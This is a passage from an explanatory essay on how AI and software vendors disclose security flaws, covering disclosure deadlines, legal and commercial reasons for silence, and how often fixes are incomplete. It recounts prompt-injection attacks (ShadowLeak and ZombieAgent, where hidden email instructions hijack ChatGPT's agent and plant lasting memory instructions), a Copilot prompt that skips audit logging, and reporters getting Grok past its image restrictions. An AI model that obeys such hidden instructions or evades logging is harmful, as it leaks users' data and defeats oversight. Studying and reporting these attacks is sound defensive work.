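Madhavapeddy concludes that automated systems are monitoring public code for fixes. That is plausible, but scanners constantly test websites for common kinds of flaw, so the timing may be partly coincidence. The experiment with his own agent is better evidence on whether withholding details protects users, because the agent found the flaw without the fix or even a precise description.

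He also cites Google figures on the average time between a patch's release and the flaw's first exploitation. It fell from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven days now, so attacks begin, on average, a week before the patch exists. This average leaves out the many flaws that nobody ever exploits, and a few very early attacks could lower it considerably. But when attackers know about a flaw before the vendor has a fix, withholding the details afterwards does little to stop them.

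For software with a public patch, withholding the cause of a vulnerability seems to protect fewer users than it once did. Fang and colleagues' agent needed a CVE description in 2024, but an attacker in 2026 can often get the same hint from the patch. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), published by the software company Red Hat, argues that the speed of AI can't override the need for a process that people run and that depends on trust. This is a fair warning about rushed coordination, but such a process wouldn't restore users' head start over attackers.

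### Applying the rule to three situations

The easiest case is a server-side fix that is already complete. Once Deloitte's service began checking who was sending requests, an attacker who read about the missing check could no longer exploit it there. Publication might prompt someone to try the same attack on other services, but missing identity checks are a well-known flaw, so the added harm is small. Customers can also use the details to look for signs of past misuse. By this rule, the vendor should promptly publish both the cause and the dates.

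That conclusion depends on the vendor having removed the cause. If the vendor has only blocked one route, the details may help attackers find another, so a short delay is reasonable while engineers finish the repair. But a vendor that withholds details for this reason shouldn't tell customers the flaw is resolved. For prompt injection, a complete repair may never come, so the vendor can't reasonably wait for one. It can omit the wording of the successful attack and still explain which safeguard failed, what the agent had access to, and how often attacks succeed now.

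Installed software is a harder case because old versions stay in use for so long. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined five products that isolate AI-written code from the rest of a computer, each using an underlying engine to do so. For engine flaws that went through coordinated disclosure, the engines' developers typically had a fix ready on the day of disclosure. The products took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt the fixes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could not determine which engine version the hosted version of one product used.

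A vendor that waited for every old version to disappear might wait more than a year, while attackers could study the fix from the first day. It makes more sense for the vendor to announce at once that an update fixes a security flaw, list the affected versions and any temporary protection, and withhold attack code for a limited period. People disagree about how long that period should be. Under Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team now publishes 90 days after it notifies the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. Users get 43 days to update if the vendor releases a fix on day 47, and none if it releases one on day 90. The team plans to shorten the limit to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

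The case for delay is strongest when several vendors share a weakness, because a vendor that publishes early may expose the others' customers. In August 2026, the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites. OpenAI's post *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work with PHP's maintainers and security companies to prepare fixes and other protections before disclosure. *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026) recounts that the companies tried to keep two flaws secret until the patches were ready in October, but the process broke down at the end, and many sites went offline as a precaution.

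The PHP case is evidence that vendors can coordinate a two-month delay but should not count on having much longer, because another firm, Wiz, independently found both flaws, and attackers might have found them too. The delay also needs an end date, or one slow vendor could keep everyone else's customers uninformed.

AI companies have started to work together on this kind of problem. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a joint response team for critical open-source projects, in June. Its founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic also relaxed the rules of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. Quartz (2026) reports that partners originally had to keep their findings inside the programme, but may now share them with regulators,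 maintainers and the public if they follow responsible-disclosure standards.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do with flaws in other people's software

Both companies use their models to look for flaws in software that other people maintain, and both have published rules for handling the flaws they find. The rules differ mainly in their deadlines.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) does not commit the company to strict publication timelines. OpenAI usually publishes details of a flaw only with the consent of the vendor or maintainer, but it may publish without consent in some circumstances, such as when attackers are already exploiting the flaw or the vendor doesn't respond.

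*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage process that OpenAI proposed after the PHP episode for critical flaws in widely used software. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners first confirm the flaw and build a fix, using AI models to search for ways around the fix and for variants of the flaw. Next, organisations that need time to prepare, such as hosting companies, get early notice. The responders then bring in governments, and once the plans are firm, the maintainers inform a wider circle of distributors and operators. After the patch ships, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

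Searching for variants before release answers part of the security argument well, because a team that has already looked for related flaws has less reason to fear that publishing the cause will lead attackers to them. The proposal also shares details according to need, so some participants get only the signs of an attack to look for in their logs, while others get working attack code. Maintainers decide who learns of the flaw early, and the responders reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaks, attackers exploit it, a public patch reveals it or the repair stalls. But OpenAI has not set a maximum length for the process, and is asking maintainers, researchers and operators how long it should be.

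Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) cuts the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others. The change applies to flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic's reason is that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so keeping it secret for 90 days is no longer realistic. The company will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch becomes available, down from 45.

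The full rules in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* are more flexible than the headline figures. A maintainer who is making progress can get another 14 days. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the target is seven days. The wording on when details are published is a little confusing. Anthropic aims to share details at the deadline or when a patch comes out, whichever is earlier, but generally waits 30 days after a patch to give full technical details. These are compatible only if the earlier publication is a summary. The security company VulnCheck criticised a previous version of the policy as contradictory.

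VulnCheck also pointed out earlier in 2026 that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without publication. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it still had not published some serious flaws that were past the deadline. It gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days, after which it plans to publish.

Anthropic's reluctance is understandable, because strict deadlines could eventually expose details of thousands of unrepaired flaws to attackers. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629 of those vulnerabilities, or about 12%. However, if Arora and colleagues' result still holds, maintainers who see deadlines pass without consequence may have less reason to hurry. Project Zero handles this better because it records its exceptions publicly and has granted only five in twelve years.

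### What the two companies do with flaws in their own products

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has set itself a comparable deadline for publishing flaws in its own products.

| Company | Flaws it finds in other people's software | Flaws that outsiders find in its own products |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No fixed deadline; usually publishes with the maintainer's consent | No fixed deadline; agrees a timetable with the finder after a fix; generally no CVE for server-side flaws |
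| Anthropic | 30 or 45 days from January 2027, with exceptions; full technical details 30 days after a patch | No fixed deadline; publishes to the extent that it chooses |

OpenAI is at least consistent in avoiding fixed deadlines in both directions. OpenAI (2025) says it will generally assign CVEs to important, exploitable vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but generally not to server-side flaws. It excludes unsafe model behaviour such as jailbreaks, in which users talk a model out of its restrictions. The policy also covers only flaws discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, which is narrower than CISA and its partners recommend.

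The server-side exception makes some sense, because security teams use CVEs largely to find outdated software on their own machines, and a customer can't update OpenAI's servers. But once repaired, these flaws are usually the safest for a vendor to explain. OpenAI could commit to publishing another kind of notice instead of CVEs, but the policy contains no such commitment.

The contrast is sharper at Anthropic, whose rules for flaws that Claude finds elsewhere don't generally cover reports that outsiders make about Anthropic's own systems. Those reports come under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, in which Anthropic asks finders not to disclose a flaw until they have written notice from the company. The company says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. It promises to work quickly with them towards "timely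 and safe disclosure", but gives no date by which they can expect to publish.

Anthropic also handles shared weaknesses differently depending on who finds them. It aims to notify all affected parties before publicizing a pattern it has found across many projects, but it asks outsiders who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately. This leaves the researcher to coordinate competitors who may not want to work together, as Guan had to do with three of them.

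Anthropic could argue that deadlines exist to make other people produce patches and that it repairs its own servers without such pressure, but this wouldn't cover software that customers install, such as Claude Code. There is also no obvious reason why Anthropic's point about rediscovery wouldn't apply to its own code. Anthropic patched the second Claude Code sandbox flaw on 31 March 2026, so under its new 30-day rule it would have published the full technical details by the end of April.

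## Why else do companies say so little?

Security can't explain why vendors leave out some details, such as the number of organisations affected by the Copilot email bug. A vendor may also not know the cause, or may worry that someone will use a detailed statement against it in court. It may want to avoid the damage from bad news, or have a policy of announcing only the flaws that customers must act on. Or it may not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. Vendors rarely say which of these reasons applied, so much of the evidence is indirect.

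### The vendor may not know the cause

The best-documented example comes from ordinary cloud software. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, and accessed the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private security experts, reconstructs what Microsoft knew and when.

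The hackers had a stolen key that Microsoft used to sign tokens, the digital passes that show a user has logged in, so they could forge tokens of their own. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens let the hackers open business and government mailboxes too. By early July Microsoft had revoked the key and fixed the flaw. It knew how the hackers had used the key but not how they had got it, and its staff drew up 46 hypotheses to investigate.

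On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published a post giving what it called the results of its investigation. It said that when a system crashed in 2021, a snapshot of the crashed program had wrongly included the key, and that the hackers had most probably taken the snapshot through an engineer's account. Soon afterwards Microsoft realised it had no evidence of any snapshot containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly.

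Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because a company that doesn't know how it lost a key can't know whether it has fixed the problem that led to the loss. Customers who trusted the September post believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the cause.

Vendors have some reason to wait until they are certain before naming a cause. Following Microsoft's early advice, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre suspected that the hackers were stealing tokens from phones and other devices, and needlessly spent two days collecting devices from victims. But the Board recommends that companies explain both what they know and what they don't, and correct mistakes promptly. In September 2023 Microsoft could have written that it did not yet know how the hackers got the key, which would have been accurate and useful to customers.

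A vendor can also lack the facts because it failed to keep the necessary records. Microsoft lacked the logs that might have shown when and how the key left its systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board wants cloud providers to keep such logs for at least two years after a key expires.

With AI products, the vendor also sometimes can't reproduce the problem. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes how Microsoft's tool for building AI agents failed to log four kinds of administrative change, including the removal of an agent's login requirement. Microsoft fixed the logging by 5 October 2025, and Datadog, a monitoring company, confirmed that all four kinds were logged. By mid-November, two were no longer logged reliably. Microsoft said in December that another fix was coming, but in March 2026 it told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the problem.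 At that point, Microsoft may not have identified a cause that it could report.

But a vendor that doesn't know the cause can still publish dates, products and the number of customers affected. Ignorance also doesn't explain the Copilot email notice, because engineers who began deploying a patch within hours presumably knew much more about the defect than "a code issue".

### Opponents can use the details in court

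Suppose one of the three colleagues in the invented case sues the vendor over the leaked salaries. The colleague would probably have to show that the vendor was careless, and the level 5 statement that "our release tests did not cover it" would be strong evidence of that. In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to fix things. The rule doesn't give the same protection to a company's public explanation of what went wrong, so a lawyer might advise the vendor to make the repair and say little about it.

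Companies seldom admit to this motive. In the Exchange Online case, the closest Microsoft came to an admission was when the Cyber Safety Review Board asked it about correcting its post. Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations "would entail disclosure of attorney-client privileged information", meaning confidential legal advice that a court normally can't force a company to reveal. Lawyers evidently took part in the discussion about the post, but the reply doesn't show whether fear of a lawsuit caused the delay.

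The evidence is better for companies that have suffered a cyberattack. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than sixty people who work on responses to such attacks. They found that lawyers often told outside investigators not to recommend security improvements, and restricted which of the client's staff could see the conclusions, to keep the material out of later lawsuits. Vendors announcing a fix are in a somewhat different position, but if a company's own engineers don't receive the full findings, its customers are unlikely to.

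Legal risk may explain better than security why companies leave out the number of customers affected, because a count would help lawyers estimate the size of a group claim. It is a weaker excuse for leaving out the affected versions or settings, which customers need to know to limit the damage. Saying too little can also create legal risk under securities and incident-reporting law.

### Bad news costs money

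Telang and Wattal (2007) measured this cost in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*. They collected reports of software flaws from newspapers and industry sources such as CERT, and compared each vendor's share price with the price expected from the wider market's movements. On average, a vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value when a flaw became public. The loss was larger when the flaw was severe, the vendor was small, its market was competitive or it had no patch ready.

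An average loss of 0.6% is enough to make executives nervous, but it is a weak argument for short advisories. The study compares news of a flaw with no news, not detailed announcements with vague ones. A vendor that has already admitted to a flaw may lose little more by explaining it. The result on patches suggests that investors care a lot about whether the problem is over, which gives vendors a reason to announce a fix and make it sound complete. The data are also about two decades old, and the method doesn't work for AI companies whose shares don't trade publicly. Those companies still have reputations to protect, but nobody seems to have measured how much disclosing an AI flaw hurts them.

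Silence can also damage a company's reputation if someone else reveals the flaw. In August 2025 the German technology site heise online published *AI assistant: Microsoft's Copilot falsified access logs for months*, which said Microsoft had concealed the problem. Microsoft had decided not to announce it because of a policy on which fixes warrant a notice.

### Policies that reserve notices for customers who must act

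Cloud companies traditionally announced a flaw only if customers had to do something about it. Microsoft's *Understanding Service Health communications for Azure vulnerabilities*, an undated guide to its cloud platform, says that publicly disclosed flaws get a CVE number when they "require customer action". This helps security teams, who already have far too many notices to read, spend their time on the ones that require action.

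The Cyber Safety Review Board objected that customers can't judge the risk of depending on a provider if they never hear about the flaws it has fixed. It recommended that cloud companies publish CVEs for all vulnerabilities, including those that need no action from customers. Microsoft met part of this recommendation in June 2024, when it promised in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) to publish CVEs for "critical" cloud vulnerabilities even when customers had nothing to install. It also added a filter that let customers hide these notices.

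Microsoft supported the change by quoting new CVE programme rules. Under these rules, a company that assigns CVEs *should* assign one if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if it requires "action or risk assessment" by anyone else. Microsoft emphasised the "or". Its own promise was still narrower, because customers may well need to assess the risk from a flaw that Microsoft rates below critical.

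A year later, a flaw of this kind came up in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which normally records the files it opens for a user in an audit log. Companies use the log to investigate leaks and to show regulators who has seen what. Zack Korman, who works at the security-training company Pistachio, describes the flaw in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. On 4 July 2025 he found that a simple change of wording could make Copilot summarise a file without recording it in the log. A departing employee could have gone through confidential files without the log showing it. Korman found the flaw while testing something else, so he thinks ordinary users would have triggered it by accident.

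Microsoft told Korman on 2 August that it would release a full fix on 17 August. When he asked about a CVE, it replied that it assigns them when customers need to "take action to stay protected", and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. That was the old rule, and Korman sent Microsoft a link to its 2024 policy. Microsoft answered that he might not have "full visibility into how MSRC approaches these cases" (MSRC is its security response centre), and that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers. These replies come from Korman's account, and heise online's story includes no separate statement from Microsoft.

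Korman concedes that the second answer is consistent with Microsoft's policy, but he objects to the policy itself. Customers did have a risk to assess, so under the CVE programme's wording the flaw deserved an identifier, whatever severity Microsoft gave it. This seems right. The repair worked for new requests. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a test in which the log again listed the files Copilot had read. But according to heise online, companies may never be able to trace the accesses that the log missed. A hospital that had used its July log to show that nobody had opened a patient's file would have needed to know that the log was unreliable. The gap may have been a year old by then, because another researcher, Michael Bargury, had presented the same problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

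Even when Microsoft rates a cloud flaw as critical, the notice can be very short. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-42824, states that the company has "fully mitigated" the flaw and is publishing the CVE "to provide further transparency". As in the March record for Copilot, the description is one sentence about command injection, and it doesn't name the safeguard that failed. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident monitor, is more informative, explaining that attackers could combine prompt injection with web security weaknesses and use a specially made link to steal emails and authentication codes.

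Under Microsoft's policy, the company's own severity rating therefore determines whether customers learn of a repaired cloud flaw through a CVE. Microsoft rated the Copilot Studio logging gaps "important" as well. The policy doesn't explain saying nothing at all, because Microsoft can notify customers without a CVE. It told administrators about the Copilot email bug in a service notice, and it could have done the same for the audit log.

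### The vendor may not call it a vulnerability

A report that the vendor rejects is unlikely to end in an advisory. The best available evidence on what vendors accept is a survey of 264 AI vendors by Piao and colleagues. It found that 48 vendors (18%) had policies that mention AI flaws, while 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind. About half of the companies that provide AI models mentioned AI flaws, and only 8% had no channel, compared with 68% of data-science platform vendors.

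Some policies list the types of AI flaw that the vendor will or won't accept reports about. The table shows how often the researchers found each type in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a proprietary model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
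| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors nearly always accept a flaw if they define it by a familiar security failure, such as access to someone else's data, but are much less willing if they define it by what the model does. Eight vendors excluded some AI flaws because reporters could not show enough impact, and seven excluded some because they considered the behaviour normal for a model. Google, for example, argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That argument is fair when someone persuades a chatbot to write an offensive poem, but less convincing for an agent that can send emails or change files, since the effects may extend beyond the session.

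Percentages based on such small numbers can mislead. The researchers report that prompt injection was in scope 71% of the time, but this means 10 of the 14 policies that took a position on it, out of 264 vendors. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still deal with such flaws. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code and published an advisory about it. Policies were also changing quickly. At least twenty companies revised their rules on AI flaws in 2024, and more than fifteen did so in the first eight months of 2025.

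More importantly, the study measures which reports vendors will accept and provides little information about what they publish. Piao and colleagues place Anthropic and Google among the nine vendors that most actively encourage reports of AI flaws, yet both paid Guan for his findings about their coding agents without issuing an advisory. Similarly, Microsoft announced in December 2025 that all its online services would qualify for bug bounties by default (SiliconANGLE, 2025). This gives researchers more to report but doesn't promise customers any more information.

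A company can also fix a flaw without public notice because it disputes that the flaw is a vulnerability. Windows Report's *Researcher Claims Microsoft Silently Patched Azure Backup for AKS Vulnerability* describes a report that Justin O'Leary sent to Microsoft in March 2026. He said a user with limited backup permissions could take full control of a group of servers in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft rejected the report in April and issued no CVE. O'Leary claims the company then quietly changed how the product behaved. The change might have had another purpose, but if he is right, Microsoft gave its customers a security fix for something it had decided was not a vulnerability.

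### What customers should conclude from silence

An economic theory of voluntary disclosure predicts much more openness than this. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, set out the theory. They consider a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it at no cost, and who may stay silent but can't lie. If buyers know all this, they should treat silence as bad news, so sellers should end up disclosing nearly everything.

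Suppose five vendors have each repaired a similar flaw. Each knows the cause and how good its repair is, but customers don't. If customers knew this too, they would pay $100 per user for the best vendor's product, $80 for the next, then $60, $40 and $20. Customers can't tell silent vendors apart, so they will pay each of them the average value of the silent vendors' products.

| Round | Vendors still silent | What customers pay a silent vendor | Who decides to disclose |
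|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100, $80, $60, $40, $20 | $60 | The $100 and $80 vendors |
| 2 | $60, $40, $20 | $40 | The $60 vendor |
| 3 | $40, $20 | $30 | The $40 vendor |
| 4 | $20 | $20 | Nobody else gains by it |

Each time the better vendors disclose, the average quality of the silent ones falls, which gives the best of them a reason to disclose too. Economists call this unravelling. By the end, only one vendor is silent, and customers can correctly assume it is the worst.

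*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed that the process can stop early if some firms have nothing to disclose and can't prove it. Suppose the example also includes five vendors that have to stay silent because they haven't found the cause of their flaw. They have the same range of quality as the first five, and are worth $60 each on average. When all ten are silent, customers pay $60, so the $100 and $80 vendors disclose. The average for the remaining eight is $52.50, so the $60 vendor discloses too. That leaves seven silent vendors with an average of about $51.40. The $40 and $20 vendors would lose money by disclosing, so they stay silent, and customers can't distinguish them from the five that don't know the cause.

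The worst vendor now gets $51.40 instead of $20. Part of that gain comes from the five uninformed vendors, which receive less than the $60 they are worth on average. They would benefit from being able to prove they don't know the cause, for example by letting an outside investigator examine their records.

Silence hides more when customers can believe that the vendor doesn't know the cause. If only one vendor had failed to find the cause, customers would pay $40 for a product whose vendor stayed silent. Engineers who have fixed a missing permission check almost certainly know what was wrong with the code, so customers have good reason to be suspicious when a vendor won't explain. When a model behaves differently after retraining, the vendor may well not know why. Customers can then infer less from silence, so a vendor with an embarrassing explanation can hide it more easily than a conventional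 software company could.

Disclosure also has costs, which the basic theory leaves out. Suppose disclosing costs a vendor $25 per user in legal risk and bad publicity. In the original group of five, only the $100 and $80 vendors would then disclose. The $60 vendor would net $35 by disclosing but $40 by staying silent. Even a vendor with a fairly good repair may have a sensible commercial reason to say nothing.

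Real customers may not be as suspicious as the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested a version of this game in a laboratory and found that people who received no information tended to guess too favourably about what the other player was hiding. Vendors can also publish incorrect information, as Microsoft did in September 2023, whereas the theory assumes that every disclosure is true.

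The theory also assumes that customers know there is something to disclose. Microsoft's customers could ask awkward questions about the Copilot email bug because they had seen a notice. Companies using Copilot in July 2025 had no reason to wonder about their audit logs, so they could infer nothing from Microsoft's silence until Korman published his post.

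## How much can an outsider infer from the word "fixed"?

When a vendor announces a fix, customers learn that there was a vulnerability and that the vendor thinks it is resolved. They usually also want to know whether the fix is complete, meaning that it removes the root cause, so that variants of the original attack fail too. How much they can infer about this from the announcement depends on how often vendors say "fixed" when a repair is incomplete.

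### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 vendors have each fixed a flaw, and 70% of the fixes are complete. A customer who knows only this should estimate a 70% chance that a particular fix is complete.

Vendors with complete fixes say "fixed" 95% of the time. Vendors with incomplete fixes say it 90% of the time, mostly in good faith, because they repeated the original attack and saw it fail. That makes 665 announcements from the 700 vendors with complete fixes and 270 from the other 300. About 71% of these 935 announcements are right, so reading "fixed" raises the customer's estimate that the fix is complete by about one percentage point, from 70%.

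Now suppose a vendor explains the cause and describes how it retested the product. Suppose also that vendors could support such an account for 90% of complete fixes but only 20% of incomplete ones. They could support it for some incomplete fixes because a vendor can misidentify the cause or run a retest that misses the variants. That gives 630 complete fixes and 60 incomplete ones, so a customer who reads such an account should put the chance that the fix is complete at about 91%.

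Bayes' rule gives the same answers more directly. The customer starts with odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33, that the fix is complete, and multiplies them by how much more likely a vendor with a complete fix is to make the statement than a vendor with an incomplete one. For "fixed", that ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which barely changes the odds. For the detailed account, it is 0.90/0.20, or 4.5, which raises the odds to 10.5.

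Outsiders could infer more from "fixed" if vendors used the word more carefully. If vendors with incomplete fixes said "fixed" only 30% of the time, the same announcement would raise the estimated probability of a complete fix to 88%. Vendors could get closer to that rate by looking for variants of the vulnerability before announcing a fix, as CISA and its partners recommend.

A detailed account is also weaker evidence if vendors often get the details wrong, as Microsoft did in its September 2023 post about the stolen key. If half of the vendors with incomplete fixes could publish an equally convincing account, reading one would raise the estimate to only 81%.

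Few AI vendors currently publish such accounts, so a missing one gives customers little evidence about whether a fix is complete. If every vendor that could support an account published it, a fix without one would have only a 23% chance of being complete. If only one in ten of those vendors did, the chance would be 68%, hardly lower than before considering the missing account.

### How often conventional fixes are incomplete

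The 70% in the example is invented, but researchers have measured something similar for ordinary software. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), Li and Paxson examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects and found that about 7% of the security fixes were incomplete.

The figures look much worse in Google's reviews of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploited before the vendor had a fix. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, found that 25% of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. She thought more thorough investigation and patching could have prevented them. Stone (2022) counted 18 zero-days between January and 15 June 2022, and at least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched.

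Attackers exploited 41 zero-day vulnerabilities in all of 2022, according to TechTarget's *Google: 41 zero-day vulnerabilities exploited in 2022*. The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities* adds that more than 20% were variants of flaws that attackers had already exploited. In those cases, the vendor had known that someone was interested in the original flaw, but attackers were still able to exploit a variant of it.

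These results don't contradict Li and Paxson's. Li and Paxson measured the share of fixes that were incomplete, while Stone measured the share of exploited flaws that were variants of earlier flaws. Suppose vendors make 1,000 fixes and 70 are incomplete. If attackers get around nine of those 70 and also exploit nine unrelated flaws, half of the exploited flaws are variants even though 93% of the fixes are complete. Attackers may also look for variants on purpose, since they can use an old fix as a starting point.

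Li and Paxson's figure is the better starting point for a customer who wants to know whether a fix is complete. Stone's figures are more useful for deciding how much effort to put into checking, because they suggest that incomplete fixes cause a large share of the most serious attacks. The table shows how the example changes with the starting estimate when the other illustrative figures stay the same.

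| Starting estimate that a fix is complete | After "fixed" | After an account of the cause and a retest |
|---|---|---|
| 93% (from Li and Paxson) | 93% | 98% |
| 70% (the example) | 71% | 91% |
| 50% | 51% | 82% |

Even careful engineers leave some fixes incomplete. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, follow stricter procedures for security fixes than for other repairs. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) found that they still make mistakes, and traced the root causes of 26 incomplete fixes.

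A complete fix can also be undone later. Stone (2022) describes a flaw in Apple's Safari browser that developers fixed in 2013 and accidentally brought back in 2016, and that attackers were exploiting in 2022. This happens to AI products too. The logging gaps that Datadog found in Copilot Studio had partly returned within weeks of a Datadog retest that found them fixed.

Li and Paxson's 7% probably applies reasonably well to ordinary code inside AI products, such as the missing identity check in Deloitte's assistant. It may be too low, because outsiders can't inspect a server-side fix and point out mistakes as they can with an open-source one. The figure is not much use for changes to a model's behaviour, where there is usually no single defect to remove. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI vendors' fixes are incomplete, so the best evidence comes from a few cases in which outsiders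 retested a product after the vendor changed it.

### Radware's tests of ChatGPT

In June 2025, researchers at the security firm Radware found that hidden instructions in an email could take over ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which can search a user's inbox and write a report on what it finds. An attacker could have used this flaw, which Radware called ShadowLeak, to obtain private information from the inbox without the user clicking on anything. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so a customer's own security tools would have detected almost no sign of the leak.

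According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, Radware reported the flaw on 18 June, OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed it, and OpenAI marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware had seen no sign that attackers used it. OpenAI told The Record that it was "continually improving safeguards" against exploits such as prompt injection. In the comments The Record quotes, OpenAI didn't name the safeguard that had failed or describe what it had changed.

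SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* reports that Radware tried the attack again and confirmed that it no longer worked, but warned that "a fairly large threat surface" remained undiscovered. The article doesn't report how many times Radware repeated the attack, which matters because the attack was never perfectly reliable. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) reports that the simplest version worked about half the time and that more refined versions did considerably better.

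A single failed attempt at the simplest version would therefore have been very little evidence of a fix, because half of such attempts would have failed before it too. Five failures in a row would be better evidence, since that would happen only 3% of the time if nothing had changed. But if OpenAI had cut the success rate to 5% instead of zero, five failures in a row would still happen 77% of the time.

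On 26 September 2025, 23 days after OpenAI marked ShadowLeak as resolved, Radware reported a new attack. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI had responded to earlier attacks by restricting one way for data to leave ChatGPT, and the firm's researchers got around the restriction. Hidden instructions could once again make ChatGPT leak information from a connected inbox. They could also plant lasting instructions in the chatbot's memory, so the leak continued in later conversations.

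On 29 September, Radware submitted a stronger version that it said worked every time. Bugcrowd, which receives such reports for OpenAI, reproduced it the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* also dates the report to September and the fix to 16 December, and includes no comment from OpenAI.

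In September, "resolved" was accurate if it meant that the attack Radware had reported no longer worked, but customers would have been wrong to conclude that a stranger's email could no longer make ChatGPT leak their data. According to Radware, the first fix blocked one attack route, but the model would still follow hidden instructions. Radware says the new flaw is in the guardrails that protect against prompt injection (Radware, 2026).

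Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise how much remains unfixed, but Bugcrowd reproduced the second attack and OpenAI evidently thought it was worth fixing. The case is good evidence that an honest retest can find no problem while a closely related attack still works. It doesn't show how often this happens, because it involves only one product and one very persistent team.

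### Reuters' tests of Grok

The tests of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, concern a safety policy, not a security breach. Around the start of 2026, people on Musk's social network X were using Grok on a large scale to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account that said "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The account normally publishes text that the model generates, so it isn't clear whether anyone at xAI had approved this statement.

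X made a more formal announcement on 14 January. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "implemented technological measures" to stop "the Grok account" from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The Grok account replies to users publicly on X. People can also use Grok privately, which the quoted sentence doesn't cover, although Bloomberg's headline suggests it does.

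*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) describes how nine Reuters reporters then tested what Grok would still do. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the fullest account of the method. The six men and three women, in the US and the UK, uploaded photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed. They asked Grok to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, often adding that the person had not consented. They did not ask for full nudity or sex acts.

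| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images produced | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 successful cases in the first batch, the reporters told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they said they would use the image to degrade the person. The first batch began on the day of X's announcement, so some of those prompts might have reached Grok before the company finished its changes. That can't explain the results of the second batch, which came nearly two weeks later.

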